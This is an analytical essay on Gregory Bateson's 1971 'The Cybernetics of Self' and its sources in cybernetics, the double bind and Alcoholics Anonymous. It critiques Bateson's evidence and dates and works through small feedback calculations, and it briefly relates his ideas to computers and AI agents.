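# Gregory Bateson's "The Cybernetics of 'Self': A Theory of Alcoholism" (1971)

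## What Bateson and Alcoholics Anonymous had worked out before 1971

The English anthropologist Gregory Bateson published "The Cybernetics of 'Self': A Theory of Alcoholism" in the journal *Psychiatry* (volume 34, number 1) in 1971 and reprinted it the next year in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, a collection of his papers. He argues that an alcoholic who tries to master drink by willpower relies on a false idea of the self as commander of the rest of his personality. Drunkenness gives him brief, subjective relief from that idea. Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), a fellowship in which alcoholics help one another stay sober, gives him a truer idea of the self as part of something larger that it cannot command.

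The essay's general theory comes from cybernetics, the study of how machines, animals and societies regulate themselves by responding to the results of their own behaviour. Most of the details come from AA. Bateson often spends only a sentence or two on ideas that had taken him years to develop.

### Symmetrical and complementary relationships

The oldest of these ideas comes from Bateson's work in anthropology. In a 1935 article on contact between cultures, and again in *Naven* (1936), his book on the Iatmul people of New Guinea, he examined how two people or groups shape each other's behaviour. A relationship is symmetrical when both sides act alike and more of the behaviour from one provokes more of it from the other, as with nations in an arms race, boxers, or neighbours who keep up with each other's purchases. A relationship is complementary when the two sides act in different ways that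 fit together, and more of one behaviour prompts more of the other, as with care and dependence, or watching and showing off. The labels apply to particular behaviour, so one pair can show both patterns at once. Bateson gives the example of two people who compete at giving presents. Each gift is complementary, since one gives and the other receives, but the competition is symmetrical.

Either pattern can escalate progressively, a process Bateson named schismogenesis. He wrote in the 1935 article that if two groups answer boasting with boasting, each will drive the other to boast more, and unless something restrains them the rivalry will end in hostility and breakdown. He thought this process was already far advanced among the nations of Europe. In a complementary relationship, escalation makes the two sides more unlike. His example in the alcoholism essay is a parent's care for a dependent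 child, which he says can become "monstrous". He does not spell out the steps, but presumably the parent's help gives the child less practice at managing alone, and the child's growing helplessness then calls for more help.

Bateson was at first tentative about what might stop an escalation. In 1935 he suggested that perhaps no healthy relationship is purely of one kind, and that a small amount of the other kind steadies it. An English squire stands above his villagers all year, not always comfortably, but playing against them as an equal in a single cricket match may improve their relations disproportionately.

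In a 1942 paper on morale and national character, Bateson gave a reason why mixing symmetrical and complementary patterns might reduce schismogenesis. A symmetrical rival tries harder when the other side looks strong and slackens when it looks weak. Bateson noted, for example, that Dunkirk stimulated British morale. Someone in a struggle for dominance, which is a complementary pattern, does the opposite, pressing on against weakness and subsiding before strength. A person with both attitudes who faces a powerful opponent is therefore inclined both to try harder and to give way, and the effects at least partly cancel. The alcoholism essay turns this suggestion into a rule that mixing the patterns "necessarily" reduces schismogenesis, so an arms race will slow if the two nations accept some dominance, dependence or admiration between them. Bateson deduces this from his definitions and offers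 no case in which anyone measured the slowing. He needs the rule because he goes on to treat the alcoholic's fight with the bottle as an arms race.

### Learning, feedback and the double bind

Also in 1942, Bateson asked how people come to expect one kind of situation rather than another. Experimental psychologists knew that subjects get better at similar experiments with practice. For example, someone who memorises many lists of nonsense syllables learns the later lists faster than the early ones. Bateson called the learning of a single list proto-learning and the improvement from list to list deutero-learning. He suggested plotting this improvement by stopping every experiment after the same number of trials and recording the share of correct answers.

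Bateson was interested in what else the subject learns along the way. In a Pavlovian experiment, meat powder follows the buzzer whatever the dog does. An animal that had only such experiences would become a fatalist, able to read omens and prepare for what was coming but never to change it. A dog that gets food by lifting a leg has reason to think that its actions bring results. People learn such lessons from language, example and tone of voice as well as from reward and punishment, and the lessons become what others call fatalism, free will or dominance. In this sense, deutero-learning, which Bateson later renamed Learning II, is learning what kind of situation one is in and so acquiring habits of character.

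Bateson expected experiments on it to be "almost impossible". In the alcoholism essay, he uses the idea with some caution, to describe a trait by asking what situations would have taught it. He adds in a footnote that the trait might still be inborn.

Bateson learned about feedback that same year at a Macy Foundation conference, where the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the engineer Julian Bigelow were talking about it excitedly. Feedback needs a circuit, a closed loop of causes in which the effects of an action influence the next action. Negative feedback reduces a deviation. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when a room cools and off when it warms. Positive feedback enlarges a deviation, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and a hum grows into a howl. If nothing in the circuit corrects the growth, the result is a runaway.

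After the war Bateson joined the Macy Conferences on Cybernetics, which McCulloch chaired and whose members included the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann. Bateson later wrote that *Naven* had brought him to the edge of cybernetics, but that he had lacked the concept of negative feedback. This gap shows in the 1935 article, which lists things that might restrain an escalation, such as a common enemy or a trade of sago for fish that makes two groups depend on each other, but gives no general account of restraint. With the vocabulary of cybernetics, Bateson could describe schismogenesis as positive feedback that nothing corrects.

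In 1956, a research group that Bateson led in Palo Alto, California, introduced the double bind. Bateson, Don Jackson, Jay Haley and John Weakland defined it as a repeated situation in which someone the victim depends on forbids or demands something under threat of punishment. A second message, often in gesture or tone of voice, contradicts the first at a more abstract level and also carries a threat. The victim can neither leave nor comment on the contradiction, so every available response is wrong. After enough repetition, the victim comes to expect the pattern, and a fragment of it is enough to bring on panic or rage.

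They illustrate the double bind with a Zen master who holds a stick over a pupil's head and threatens to strike if the pupil calls the stick real, calls it unreal, or says nothing. The pupil might take the stick away, and the master might accept that answer. A child caught between a parent's contradictory messages has no comparable escape. The four men were looking for the origins of schizophrenia, but Bateson later saw a double bind in the defeated drinker's predicament as well.

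### Alcoholics Anonymous

AA developed outside psychiatry and the universities. Its founders were William G. Wilson, a New York stockbroker, and Robert Holbrook Smith, a surgeon in Akron, Ohio, whom members know as Bill W. and Dr. Bob. EBSCO's *Formation of Alcoholics Anonymous* dates its founding to 10 June 1935. Srivastava and Gold (2025) recount its origins in *A Tragedy of Errors*, a review of psychedelic treatments for alcohol problems. Wilson had taken up the practices of the Oxford Group, an evangelical Christian movement that asked its followers to examine themselves, make restitution and serve others. During his third hospital stay for alcohol withdrawal, he had a sudden spiritual experience, and he never drank again. His doctors were giving him belladonna, which some writers suspect contributed to the experience. He spent the next six months trying to persuade other alcoholics,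 without success until he met Smith.

Bateson writes that Wilson reached his low point in 1939, the day Dr. William D. Silkworth diagnosed him as a hopeless alcoholic, and that AA's history begins there. The date cannot be right, since AA was already four years old by then. The book *Alcoholics Anonymous*, in which the members set out their programme of recovery as Twelve Steps, did appear in 1939.

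Bateson's argument relies most on the first two steps in Alcoholics Anonymous' *The Twelve Steps*. Step One is "We admitted we were powerless over alcohol — that our lives had become unmanageable." Step Two is "Came to believe that a Power greater than ourselves could restore us to sanity." The later steps include taking a moral inventory and, in the twelfth, helping other alcoholics. Each member may understand the Power, or God, in their own way.

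In AA's view, a drinker becomes able to take the first step by "hitting bottom", a moment of defeat that leaves the alcoholic open to change. It may come with an accident, the loss of a job or a marriage, an attack of delirium tremens, or an alcoholic blackout. One member told Bateson that bottom is different for different men and that some may be dead before they reach it. Defeat alone does not bring recovery. Srivastava and Gold point out that AA's literature makes the first step a precondition, with eleven more steps to work through.

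Wilson published a first version of the Twelve Traditions, AA's rules for running itself, in the fellowship's magazine in 1946, and AA formally adopted them in 1950. According to Origins' *A Brief History of Alcoholics Anonymous*, from Ohio State University, the founders had left the Oxford Group over its lack of democracy, and that experience informed the Traditions. Under the Traditions, AA is highly decentralised and has no central leader, and those who hold office are "but trusted servants". Members stay anonymous in public, and AA's single purpose is to carry its message to alcoholics who want it. Bateson had planned to write only about addiction, but this way of organising people interested him so much that he widened the essay to include it.

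### Tiebout on surrender and compliance

By 1971, AA members had been saying for more than thirty years that an alcoholic recovers by giving up the fight. The psychiatrist Harry Tiebout, who had observed AA as an outsider since 1939, had brought the claim into the medical literature. In *The Act of Surrender in the Therapeutic Process*, Tiebout (1949) described a businessman in his fifties whose associates called him Napoleon. For years the man had come to Blythewood, where Tiebout treated patients, to dry out, and had left on his own terms. Then his wife resolved to leave him if he kept drinking, his partner and several key members of the firm prepared to resign, and Tiebout refused to admit him unless he signed on for thirty days. He signed. He later said that he had felt better at once and was surprised that he didn't want to argue with anybody. He joined AA and stayed sober.

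Tiebout attributed the years of resistance to two unconscious attitudes, defiance and a grandiose belief that "there is nothing I cannot master and control". Surrender is the moment when both stop working, and nobody can make it happen by willpower. In submission, a person consciously accepts that he is beaten for now but unconsciously still expects to win one day.

Tiebout (1953), in *Surrender versus Compliance in Therapy with Special Reference to Alcoholism*, developed the contrast further, using the term compliance. His typical complier is a drinker who, at the end of a long and painful spree, sincerely tells everyone that he has had enough. But as the memory of the suffering fades, the reservations he never gave up return. He considers having one drink, and eventually he has it. Tiebout therefore held that hitting bottom is useless unless surrender follows.

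Much of this returns in Bateson's essay, which does not mention Tiebout. Bateson also describes a drinker who boasts of mastery and whose recovery begins in defeat, through a change too deep for conscious choice. Tiebout admitted that he could only speculate about why calm followed surrender, and that he still had to support his observations with clinical material. His claim that surrender brings change also could not be proved wrong, because he assumed that where no change followed there had been no surrender. AA members reasoned similarly about relapse, and tended to say that a man who went back to drinking had not yet hit bottom.

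AA's magazine called Tiebout the first psychiatrist to recognise AA's work in the heading to its 1974 reprint of *The Act of Surrender in the Therapeutic Process*. He also sat on AA's board of trustees from 1957 to 1966, according to the headnote to the *Dr. Harry Tiebout Papers*.

### Bateson's evidence

Bateson had a theory of why surrender should help, but few observations of his own to add. From 1949 to 1962 he was "Ethnologist" at the Veterans Administration Hospital in Palo Alto, free to study whatever he found interesting. For about two years between 1949 and 1952 he worked intensively with a small sample of alcoholic patients there, though he does not say how many. The men also had other diagnoses, mostly schizophrenia, and several belonged to AA. "I fear that I helped them not at all," he wrote. The rest of his material came from AA: the 1939 book, the later volume *Alcoholics Anonymous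 Comes of Age* (1957), a leaflet, and what a member told him.

Bateson had no comparison group and reported no outcomes. He credits AA with the only outstanding record of success in dealing with alcoholics but gives no figures. His two sources also overlap, since some of the patients had presumably learned to describe their drinking in AA's terms.

Bateson would probably have minded this less than most psychiatrists. In the introduction to the 1972 collection, he complained that behavioural scientists accumulate loosely defined concepts from their data and hardly ever connect them to anything better established. He also thought prediction "a rather poor test of an hypothesis". He believed research should start from both the observations, which nobody can deny, and the fundamentals of science and philosophy, which any explanation has to fit. In the alcoholism essay, cybernetics supplies the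 fundamentals, but the clinical material offers little to persuade a reader who doubts that cybernetics is fundamental.

Bateson excluded people who drink to dull grief or pain from his theory, and he allowed that other types of alcoholic may exist and that addiction in other cultures almost certainly follows a different pattern. He wrote that perhaps all of his ideas were already familiar to psychiatrists who had dealt with alcoholics or to philosophers who had thought about cybernetics. The only novelty he claimed was taking these ideas seriously as premises and bringing them together from "two too separate fields of thought".

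## 1971: the self as one part of a circuit it cannot command

The premises that Bateson wanted to take seriously concern what a mind is and where it ends. He calls a person's premises on such matters, which are mostly unconscious, an epistemology. Philosophers use that word for questions about how we know things, and ontology for questions about what exists. Bateson combines the two because what a person believes about the world shapes how he sees it and acts in it, and what he sees and does then shapes his beliefs. The premises therefore tend to confirm themselves, whether or not they are true. A cultural relativist would only describe each people's premises, but in *The Cybernetics of "Self"* Bateson says that the ordinary Western idea of the self is wrong.

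### Trees, sticks and differences

His main example is a man felling a tree with an axe. The man aims each stroke to suit the shape of the cut left by the last one, and the new stroke changes that shape again. Bateson traces this loop through differences in the tree, the retina, the brain, the muscles, the movement of the axe, and then the tree again. The self-correction depends on the whole loop, but the man says "I cut down the tree", as if a bounded self had acted on a bounded object. Bateson partly blames grammar, since "I hit the billiard ball" has the same form as "The ball hit another ball".

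A billiard ball moves with energy it receives from the ball that strikes it, whereas the woodsman's loop carries information, which Bateson defines as "a difference which makes a difference". The contrast between bark and fresh wood is a difference, and it becomes information when it alters the next stroke. The energy for that stroke comes from the man's own body, so a small signal can have a large effect. Griffiths (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Seen Through the Lens of Bateson's Ecology of Mind*, gives the example of a rattlesnake's quiet rattle, which may stir a person more than the thunder of a passing truck. Bateson points out that a silent nerve fibre differs from a firing one exactly as much as the firing one differs from it, so silence also counts as a message.

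Bateson's largest claim is that any collection of objects and events with sufficiently complex causal circuits and the right energy relations will show mental characteristics. It will respond to differences, process information and correct itself. He concludes that mind is immanent in the circuit, meaning that it exists in the working of the whole, not above it. The circuit includes unconscious processes, hormones, and the light and sound that reach a person from outside the skin. Two or more people can form such a system together.

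Bateson says that "we now know, with considerable certainty" that mind is immanent, and that this view requires assuming fewer entities than the rival view. Much of the certainty comes from how he defines "mental". If the word means responsive to difference and self-correcting, a house with a thermostat has a mental characteristic, and no experiment could show otherwise. Whether anything in the house has experiences is a separate question, and Griffiths notes that consciousness is not among Bateson's criteria for mind.

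Bateson applies the definition to the self using the example of a blind man with a stick. He asks whether the man's self begins at the tip of the stick, at the handle, or halfway up, and calls all three questions nonsense, though Griffiths takes his answer to be the tip. Differences travel along the stick to the hand and on to the brain, and a line drawn anywhere across that path would cut the circuit that guides the man's walking.

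Later writers took up similar ideas. Edwin Hutchins, who studied how teams navigate ships, credited Bateson with his sense of what unit to analyse. He treated the crew and their instruments as one unit because they do the computing together. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in "The Extended Mind" that cognition can extend into things outside the head, such as a notebook. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a causal connection to a thing does not make it part of the mind. The blind man's stick and his thinking affect each other, but the stick may still be only a tool he uses. If a causal connection were enough, the pavement would also be part of his mind, and the tree would be part of the woodsman's.

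Bateson would accept the tree as part of the system, because he includes every pathway "relevant at any given moment to any given decision". The system's boundary therefore depends on what one is trying to explain. An explanation of how the man walks must include the stick, but an explanation of how he remembers his mother probably need not. This is a sensible rule for choosing what to study, but it weakens Bateson's case against the ordinary self, because for some questions, such as who made a promise, the right boundary may be the person. He shows that the self is often the wrong unit for explaining behaviour, but not that it is a "false reification", an idea that people mistake for a thing.

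### The governor and its delay

Bateson uses a steam engine with a governor to show that no part of the circuit commands the rest. In the classic design, the engine spins a pair of weights. As it speeds up, the weights swing outward and partly close the steam valve. As it slows, they drop and the valve opens. Bateson describes the governor as a sense organ, though its name suggests a ruler. It registers the difference between the actual speed and some preferred speed, and converts that into a change in the fuel supply or the brake. The engine's other parts determine the governor's behaviour, and its own earlier behaviour does so indirectly.

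That influence takes time to travel round the circuit. Bateson writes that whether a system corrects itself, oscillates or goes into runaway depends on both this time and the combined effect of all the transformations along the way.

He gives no numbers, but a small calculation (an illustration, not Bateson's) makes the point. Let *x* be the engine's deviation from its proper speed, and let each step subtract 1.5 times *x*. If the correction uses the present value, a deviation of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, then −0.125. Each correction overshoots, but by less and less, and the engine settles. Now suppose the correction uses the value from one step earlier:

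*next deviation = present deviation − 1.5 × previous deviation*

Starting from 0 and then 1, the series continues 1, −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75, 3.625. The same effort now produces a runaway. When the deviation is −0.5, the governor should push the speed up, but it is still responding to the earlier value of 1, so it pushes the speed down to −2. Bateson makes a similar point later in the essay when he says that whether an intrusion into a system has a positive or negative effect depends on its timing.

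If the delay stays the same but the correction is gentler, with a multiplier of 0.5, the series dies away. If the multiplier is exactly 1, the series repeats for ever: 0, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1. So one loop with one delay can produce all three of Bateson's outcomes, depending on the strength of the response, and trying harder can turn a correction into a runaway.

Bateson adds that the governor has no control over these factors, and that a human governor in a social system works under the same limits. An engineer can adjust the governor from outside, but does so after watching how the engine runs, and so becomes part of a larger circuit with its own delays.

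### What is left of control

Bateson concludes from the governor that no part of such a system can have unilateral control over the whole or any other part, meaning control that the rest of the system does not influence in turn.

One objection is that a good governor does hold the engine's speed. When the load increases, the engine slows, the valve opens, and the speed returns almost to where it was. Without the governor, the speed would vary with the load. The influence runs both ways, but the governor's setting largely decides the speed, while the load decides how much steam is needed to maintain it. The American control theorist William T. Powers built a psychology on this kind of arrangement, in which living things act to keep what they perceive close to a reference value. On such a view, the engine's influence on the governor makes control possible rather than limiting it, because a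 governor unaffected by the engine's speed could not regulate it.

A defender of Bateson can reply that he never denied this. He calls "governor" a misnomer only if people take it to mean unilateral control, and he rules out control that is exempt from feedback. Read that way, his claim is correct, but it follows almost directly from what a circuit is. It still matters in practice, because anyone who tries to command a system without attending to its responses, or to the delayed effects of earlier commands, misunderstands the system and will sooner or later make things worse. But the claim does not show that a part can never keep something in a chosen state.

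Someone who decides to drink less and succeeds is as much a part of larger circuits as an alcoholic who decides the same and fails, so the general theory does not distinguish between them. Bateson needs facts about the alcoholic's particular circuit to do that, and he looks for them in the alcoholic's pride.

Control can also be a matter of degree. Guddemi (2010), in *Conscious Purpose in 2010*, defines power as a relationship in which one side adapts more than the other. Both sides still influence each other, but one has more freedom of action. Bateson distrusted the word "power" in nearly all its usual senses, but Guddemi finds him using it in much this sense in 1968, when he wrote of a rapidly changing "power ratio" (with an exclamation mark) between purposive consciousness and the environment.

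### Purposes inside larger systems

If every agent is part of a larger circuit, it matters what the agent is trying to do there. Bateson admired AA but criticised it for trying to maximise one thing, the spread of its message. In this respect, he writes, AA is "no more sophisticated than General Motors or an Occidental nation". A redwood forest has no single variable that everything else serves. He says it works towards optima rather than maxima: "Its needs are satiable, and too much of anything is toxic."

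Bateson excuses AA's single purpose because it is directed outward, towards serving others rather than beating a rival. This is only partly convincing, because an organisation can also pursue service without limit and neglect everything else. A better safeguard is perhaps that AA seeks only alcoholics who want its message, which gives it a reason to stop.

The forest is also a doubtful model. Speaking of its needs treats it as an organism. Guddemi notes that critics have long attacked that analogy, partly because ecosystems lack an organism's clear boundary and partly because rulers have used it to justify hierarchy. More recent ecology also allows for several stable states and abrupt shifts between them. Guddemi thinks Bateson's argument needs only a looser kind of system, in which some feedback loops hold certain things steady and others amplify change. Bateson's own work raises another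 difficulty, because redwoods are conifers and his 1968 paper lists "concentrated forests of conifers" among the cases where organisms modify their surroundings. In such cases, he writes, evolution tends towards ecosystems that sustain only the dominant species and its dependants.

However, the contrast between maximising one thing and keeping many things within bounds holds without the forest example. A living body needs enough water, salt and warmth, but too much of any of them can kill it.

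Bateson concludes that the unit of survival, in ethics as in evolution, is the largest system within which the creature lives, rather than the organism or the species. He warns, "If the creature destroys its environment, it destroys itself." The warning is sound, at least for a creature with nowhere else to go, but his biological claim goes further than the warning requires, because a species can depend completely on its environment without natural selection favouring whole environments over individuals.

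Bateson also thinks the danger grows with success. Technological man can now oppose the largest systems, and every battle he wins "brings a threat of disaster". Guddemi's explanation is that a powerful creature can make its surroundings adjust to it, so it has less need to notice changes than a weak creature that must do the adjusting. People who draw on many distant environments feel little when one of them deteriorates. The arithmetic of the governor suggests a second reason, since the series ran away when the response was stronger and the delay stayed the same. Technology likewise increases the strength of human action, while a forest or a fishery may take as long as ever to show the effects.

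Bateson had explained in 1968 why intelligent people might not see this coming. His paper "Effects of Conscious Purpose on Human Adaptation", written for a conference he organised at Burg Wartenstein in Austria, argues that consciousness receives only a small selection of what goes on in the mind and around it, and that purpose guides the selection. Someone who wants a result notices the steps that lead to it. He sees "only arcs of circuits", and misses the paths by which the result will come back to affect him. Because purpose skews the selection, his mistakes are systematic, and they distort how he adapts.

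In a talk from about the same time, Bateson told this as a story about the Garden of Eden. Adam, an ape, stacks one box on another to reach an apple. He and Eve are almost drunk with excitement at discovering that a plan works. They then do everything by plan, forgetting that they and the garden are systems.

The 1968 paper applies the point to companies. When "Mr. Smith" enters the boardroom, his colleagues expect him to think only of the company's purposes. Bateson therefore calls companies "aggregates of parts of persons", and is thankful that Mr. Smith cannot fully meet this expectation. This clarifies the later remark about General Motors, because such a firm takes the narrowest part of each member's mind and gives it more power than any member has alone.

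Guddemi judges the warning "sounder than ever". His ecological evidence is better than his evidence from the brain, which relies on Iain McGilchrist's 2009 book about the two hemispheres. Guddemi says McGilchrist uses the hemispheres to represent two kinds of attention, which does little to test whether purpose distorts perception as Bateson describes. Conscious thought is also more capable than the 1968 argument implies, since ecologists and cyberneticians discovered these circuits by studying them deliberately. Bateson placed more hope in love, the arts, contact with animals and religion, which he thought could widen attention beyond immediate purposes.

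### Computers and AI agents

Bateson applied the same reasoning to computers. A computer that senses its own temperature and switches on a fan shows mental characteristics in doing so. But its main function, turning inputs into outputs, is not a mental process, because the computer is "only an arc of a larger circuit" that always includes a person and an environment. Griffiths tested AI against six criteria for mind that Bateson published in 1979. Programs that manipulate symbols by fixed rules met three of them: they have interacting parts, differences trigger their activity, and they have their own energy supply. They fell short on the others, largely because their results could not change the rules they ran on. Neural networks came closer, since training changes how they process information, but only within an architecture that people had fixed. Griffiths concluded that neither kind has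 a mind in Bateson's sense, and that it is more useful to ask what sort of system a person and an AI form together. A coding agent today that runs a program, reads the error, changes the code and runs it again goes round a loop much like the woodsman's, with no person in it. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes agents that interact with one another, with financial systems and with online communities as well as with people. So the circuit no longer includes a person at every step, though someone usually sets the task and judges the result. It still includes an environment, and on Bateson's reasoning any mental characteristics belong to the agent and its environment together.

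Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, a more modest meaning than the one Bateson attacked. A thermostat does not have control in this sense, because a person chose the temperature, but an AI that behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way might. They hold that nobody has absolute control, since any control loop can fail, no system can counter every disturbance, and anyone who works through others gives them some power. This is close to the narrower reading of Bateson's claim, although they do not cite him. But they insist that this limited ability still counts as control. A delivery company, for example, does not decide how its drivers turn the wheel, yet it still gets its parcels delivered on time. People can lose this kind of control without any AI gaining it, as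 when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court.

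## 1971: from pride in self-control to surrender

The limits on control apply to everyone, so Bateson must also explain how the alcoholic differs. In *The Cybernetics of "Self"* he starts from the common belief that the causes of alcoholism lie in the alcoholic's sober life. If that life drives him to drink, Bateson reasons, then strengthening his usual way of being sober will not cure him. His sobriety must contain some error, and drunkenness must correct it, at least partly and in his own experience.

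The last step does not necessarily follow, because a drink might relieve the misery that an error causes without correcting the error, as a painkiller relieves a toothache without treating the tooth. Bateson sees this, but he has already excluded people who drink to dull pain, and he treats the grief or resentment that addicted alcoholics often mention as an excuse. He wants drunkenness to be the opposite of sobriety in some more specific way, but he sets this as a requirement for his theory rather than finding it in his patients.

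Bateson also sets aside an idea he had heard from alcoholics, that they are saner than the people around them and cannot bear it. He thinks the alcoholic shares his neighbours' mistaken premises, which they keep reinforcing, though the alcoholic may be more sensitive to the bad results. The central mistake is to divide a person into a conscious will and the rest, which the will is supposed to command. Friends and relatives tell the alcoholic to be strong, and while sober he agrees with them.

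In one of his few observations from the hospital, Bateson notes that a sober alcoholic might be secretly stocking up for his next binge, but it was almost impossible to get him to plan it openly. AA mocks such a man as "the captain of his soul", a phrase from W. E. Henley's poem "Invictus". Bateson adds that this captain can order only sobriety and is not obeyed.

### Pride and its opponents

Bateson describes what AA calls pride as the compulsion to prove "I can", which has little to do with past achievements. Once people start blaming the alcoholic for his drinking, he sets out to prove that he can stay sober or drink like anyone else. In Alcoholics Anonymous' *More About Alcoholism* (2016), an extract from the 1939 book, members list some of their attempts, which included drinking only beer, drinking only at home, never drinking in the morning, switching from scotch to brandy, swearing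 off for ever, and taking a trip or deciding against one.

A spell of sobriety is dangerous for the alcoholic because success removes the challenge of staying sober. He becomes what AA calls "cocksure", and the new challenge is to risk one drink. Bateson states the principle as "I can do something where success is improbable and failure would be disastrous." If the drinker fails, he can blame bad luck, so his idea of himself shrinks as he attributes more and more of what happens to him to outside causes.

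This pride needs an opponent, real or imagined, and Bateson thinks the opponent changes as the drinking gets worse. At first it is a friend, since two Western men drinking together customarily match each other glass for glass, and the man who is becoming addicted finds it hard to hold back. Later he drinks alone, his wife and friends call his drinking a weakness, and he insists that he is strong enough to resist the bottle. In the end he has to prove that the bottle cannot kill him. Meanwhile his wife takes charge of him, protects him or puts up with him. These are all complementary roles, and they provoke rage or shame in him because he is too proud to accept anything but a contest between equals.

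A toy example (an illustration, not Bateson's) shows what happens to a resolution when effort depends, as in any symmetrical contest, on how strong the opponent looks. Suppose that the drinker's effort equals the danger he perceives. The danger starts at 10, just after a terrible binge, and falls by 1 with each sober week, while the urge to drink stays at 4:

*effort after n sober weeks = 10 − n*

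In week 5 his effort is 5 and he holds out. It falls to 4 in week 6, equal to the urge, and to 3 in week 7, when he drinks. A worse fright only delays this, since a man who starts at 14 drinks in week 11. Bateson's account suggests that the urge would also grow, because the drink becomes the challenge. If it grows by half a point a week, the man who started at 10 drinks in week 5, when his effort is 5 and the urge is 6.5.

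Something similar happened to Wilson in the autumn of 1934. According to *Narrative Timeline of AA History* (2014), fear kept him sober after his September hospital stay. He found some work on Wall Street, which restored his confidence, and on 11 November he got drunk. Fading fear could also explain the relapse, since fear fades with time whether or not pride is involved, and Tiebout had described drinkers who relapsed as they forgot their suffering. Separating the two explanations would require records showing whether drinkers relapse soonest after a success, which Bateson did not have.

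The toy example also repeats the same cycle, whereas Bateson says the contest escalates. An arms race escalates because both nations arm, but a bottle doesn't respond to the drinker. The best explanation Bateson offers for the escalation is that the drinker keeps raising his own standard of proof. He writes that testing once whether the universe is on your side is all very well, but repeating the test "with increasing stringency" can prove only that the universe hates you. The drinker's wife and employer may also add to the escalation, since they do respond to him.

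AA tries to prevent the change of challenge by insisting "Once an alcoholic, always an alcoholic." The idea is older than AA and appears in Richard Peabody's 1931 book *The Common Sense of Drinking* as "Once a drunkard always a drunkard". Bateson compares AA's use of the slogan to the work of a Jungian analyst, who helps a patient discover his psychological type and learn to live with it. The slogan makes alcoholism part of the self, whereas a drinker who says "I can resist drinking" treats it as something outside. In the toy example, the perceived danger would stay at 10 no matter how many weeks the drinker stayed sober, and he would never reach a point where he had won.

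Alcoholics Anonymous protects the slogan from counterexamples by holding that no "real alcoholic" ever recovers control, so anyone who does was presumably never a real alcoholic. The slogan keeps a man from thinking he has won, but if his effort stayed at 10 for the rest of his life, he would still be fighting.

### Proving that self-control fails

In Bateson's second reading of the same behaviour, the drinker's pride is partly ironic, and he is unconsciously trying to prove that self-control is absurd. The reading depends on primary process, Freud's term for the kind of thinking found in dreams and the unconscious. Bateson holds that primary process has no simple way to express "not". An animal that needs to convey "I will not bite you" has to start a fight and then not bite, which is how Bateson explains play. Similarly, the alcoholic who cannot think "self-control does not work" acts out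 self-control until it collapses. Taking a drink completes the proof, and Bateson thinks the alcoholic is right to reject the idea of self-control that his friends urge on him.

Bateson himself asks how primary process could steer a person towards demonstrating a conclusion it cannot contain. He suggests a positive feedback loop in which discomfort makes the organism do more of whatever came just before the discomfort. Repeating the behaviour would confirm what caused the discomfort, and might increase it to a threshold where change becomes possible, although the threshold "might be on the other side of death". The loop answers the objection because it needs no aim, but he admits that conventional theories of learning include nothing like it.

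Bateson's evidence for the second reading is that testing self-control leads back to drinking. But a man who sincerely wanted control and lacked it would also return to drinking when he tested himself. The loop predicts more specifically that misery caused by drink leads to more drinking, but withdrawal makes this hard to test. A drink relieves the discomfort that earlier drinks produced, so ordinary learning would also keep the man drinking.

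### Drunkenness and the failing brake

On either reading, the sober alcoholic is in a miserable contest, and he can leave it by getting drunk. Bateson calls this a "complementary surrender", though the alcoholic may think of the drink as an act of spite. His anxiety and resentment vanish, he compares himself with other people less, and he often feels warmly towards them. Even if he becomes maudlin or angry, he has "become again a part of the human scene". This is the specific correction Bateson was looking for, since the sober alcoholic sets himself against everything else instead of feeling part of it.

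Bateson admits that direct data are scarce, and that distorted memories and the toxic effects of alcohol make the existing data hard to interpret. He relies instead on songs, stories and rituals, such as the wine of religious communion. These show that people use drink to bring a group together, which is weaker support for a theory about a man who now drinks alone. They also fit awkwardly with Bateson's remark that ordinary Western drinking is a friendly contest, which suggests that drink can go with rivalry as well as union.

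The relief is temporary, and repeated drunkenness leads to the panic that AA calls hitting bottom. Bateson compares it to the panic of a driver who presses what he knows is the brake and finds the car going faster. The driver discovers that the system, himself plus the vehicle, "is bigger than he is". AA's 1939 book describes a way for a doubtful reader to make this discovery early, which is to go to a bar, try to drink and stop abruptly, and do so more than once. Bateson likens the test to telling a driver to brake suddenly on a slippery road. He classes it with the "therapeutic double bind", in which a therapist pushes the patient further in the direction of his symptoms.

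A person may hit bottom several times. Bateson thinks the panic each time is a favourable moment for change, but friends, relatives or therapists may end it with drugs or reassurance. The drinker then returns to his pride, perhaps comes to depend on their help, and later hits a worse bottom. Withholding comfort would still be dangerous on Bateson's own account, because some people die before they reach the threshold.

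Bateson's main example is Silkworth's diagnosis of Wilson. According to Religion Online's *Alcoholics Anonymous*, Silkworth told Wilson that he had an obsession that condemned him to go on drinking and an "allergy", a physical sensitivity to alcohol that would drive him insane or kill him, perhaps within a year. Bateson calls this a double bind based on the alcoholic's own division between mind and body. The alcoholic's mind compels him to drink and his body's reaction to alcohol will destroy him, so he cannot escape by using his mind to command his body. Only an involuntary change in his deepest premises can make the diagnosis irrelevant. The term "double bind" fits loosely, because Silkworth gave Wilson consistent bad news rather than contradictory messages, though the news also left him with no good response.

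*Narrative Timeline of AA History* puts the diagnosis of hopelessness in September 1934, five years before Bateson's date, and cites the same page of AA's history that he does, so he probably miscopied the date. Silkworth had already explained the obsession and the allergy to Wilson that summer, and Wilson started drinking again almost as soon as he left hospital. After the September diagnosis he stayed sober for less than two months. The experience that ended his drinking came on 14 December, when he was back in hospital and deeply depressed after a visit from Ebby T., a friend who had got sober through the Oxford Group. This sequence supports Bateson's view that a bottom is only an opportunity, but it counts against treating the diagnosis as the moment when Wilson changed.

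Silkworth nevertheless thought the diagnosis useful. In April 1935, after Wilson had failed to sober up anyone else, Silkworth advised him to stop preaching about his spiritual experience and start with the medical facts, to break down the alcoholic's ego. Wilson took this approach with Smith the following month. Smith went on one more binge in June and then stopped for good. He had been attending Oxford Group meetings for about two years, so his case cannot show how much the diagnosis contributed.

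### Surrender as a change of premises

In AA's first step, the drinker admits that he is powerless over alcohol. Bateson writes that "Philosophically viewed, this first step is not a surrender", but a change in the drinker's epistemology "from an incorrect to a more correct" one. The experience of defeat begins this change, because the drinker has met something stronger than his will.

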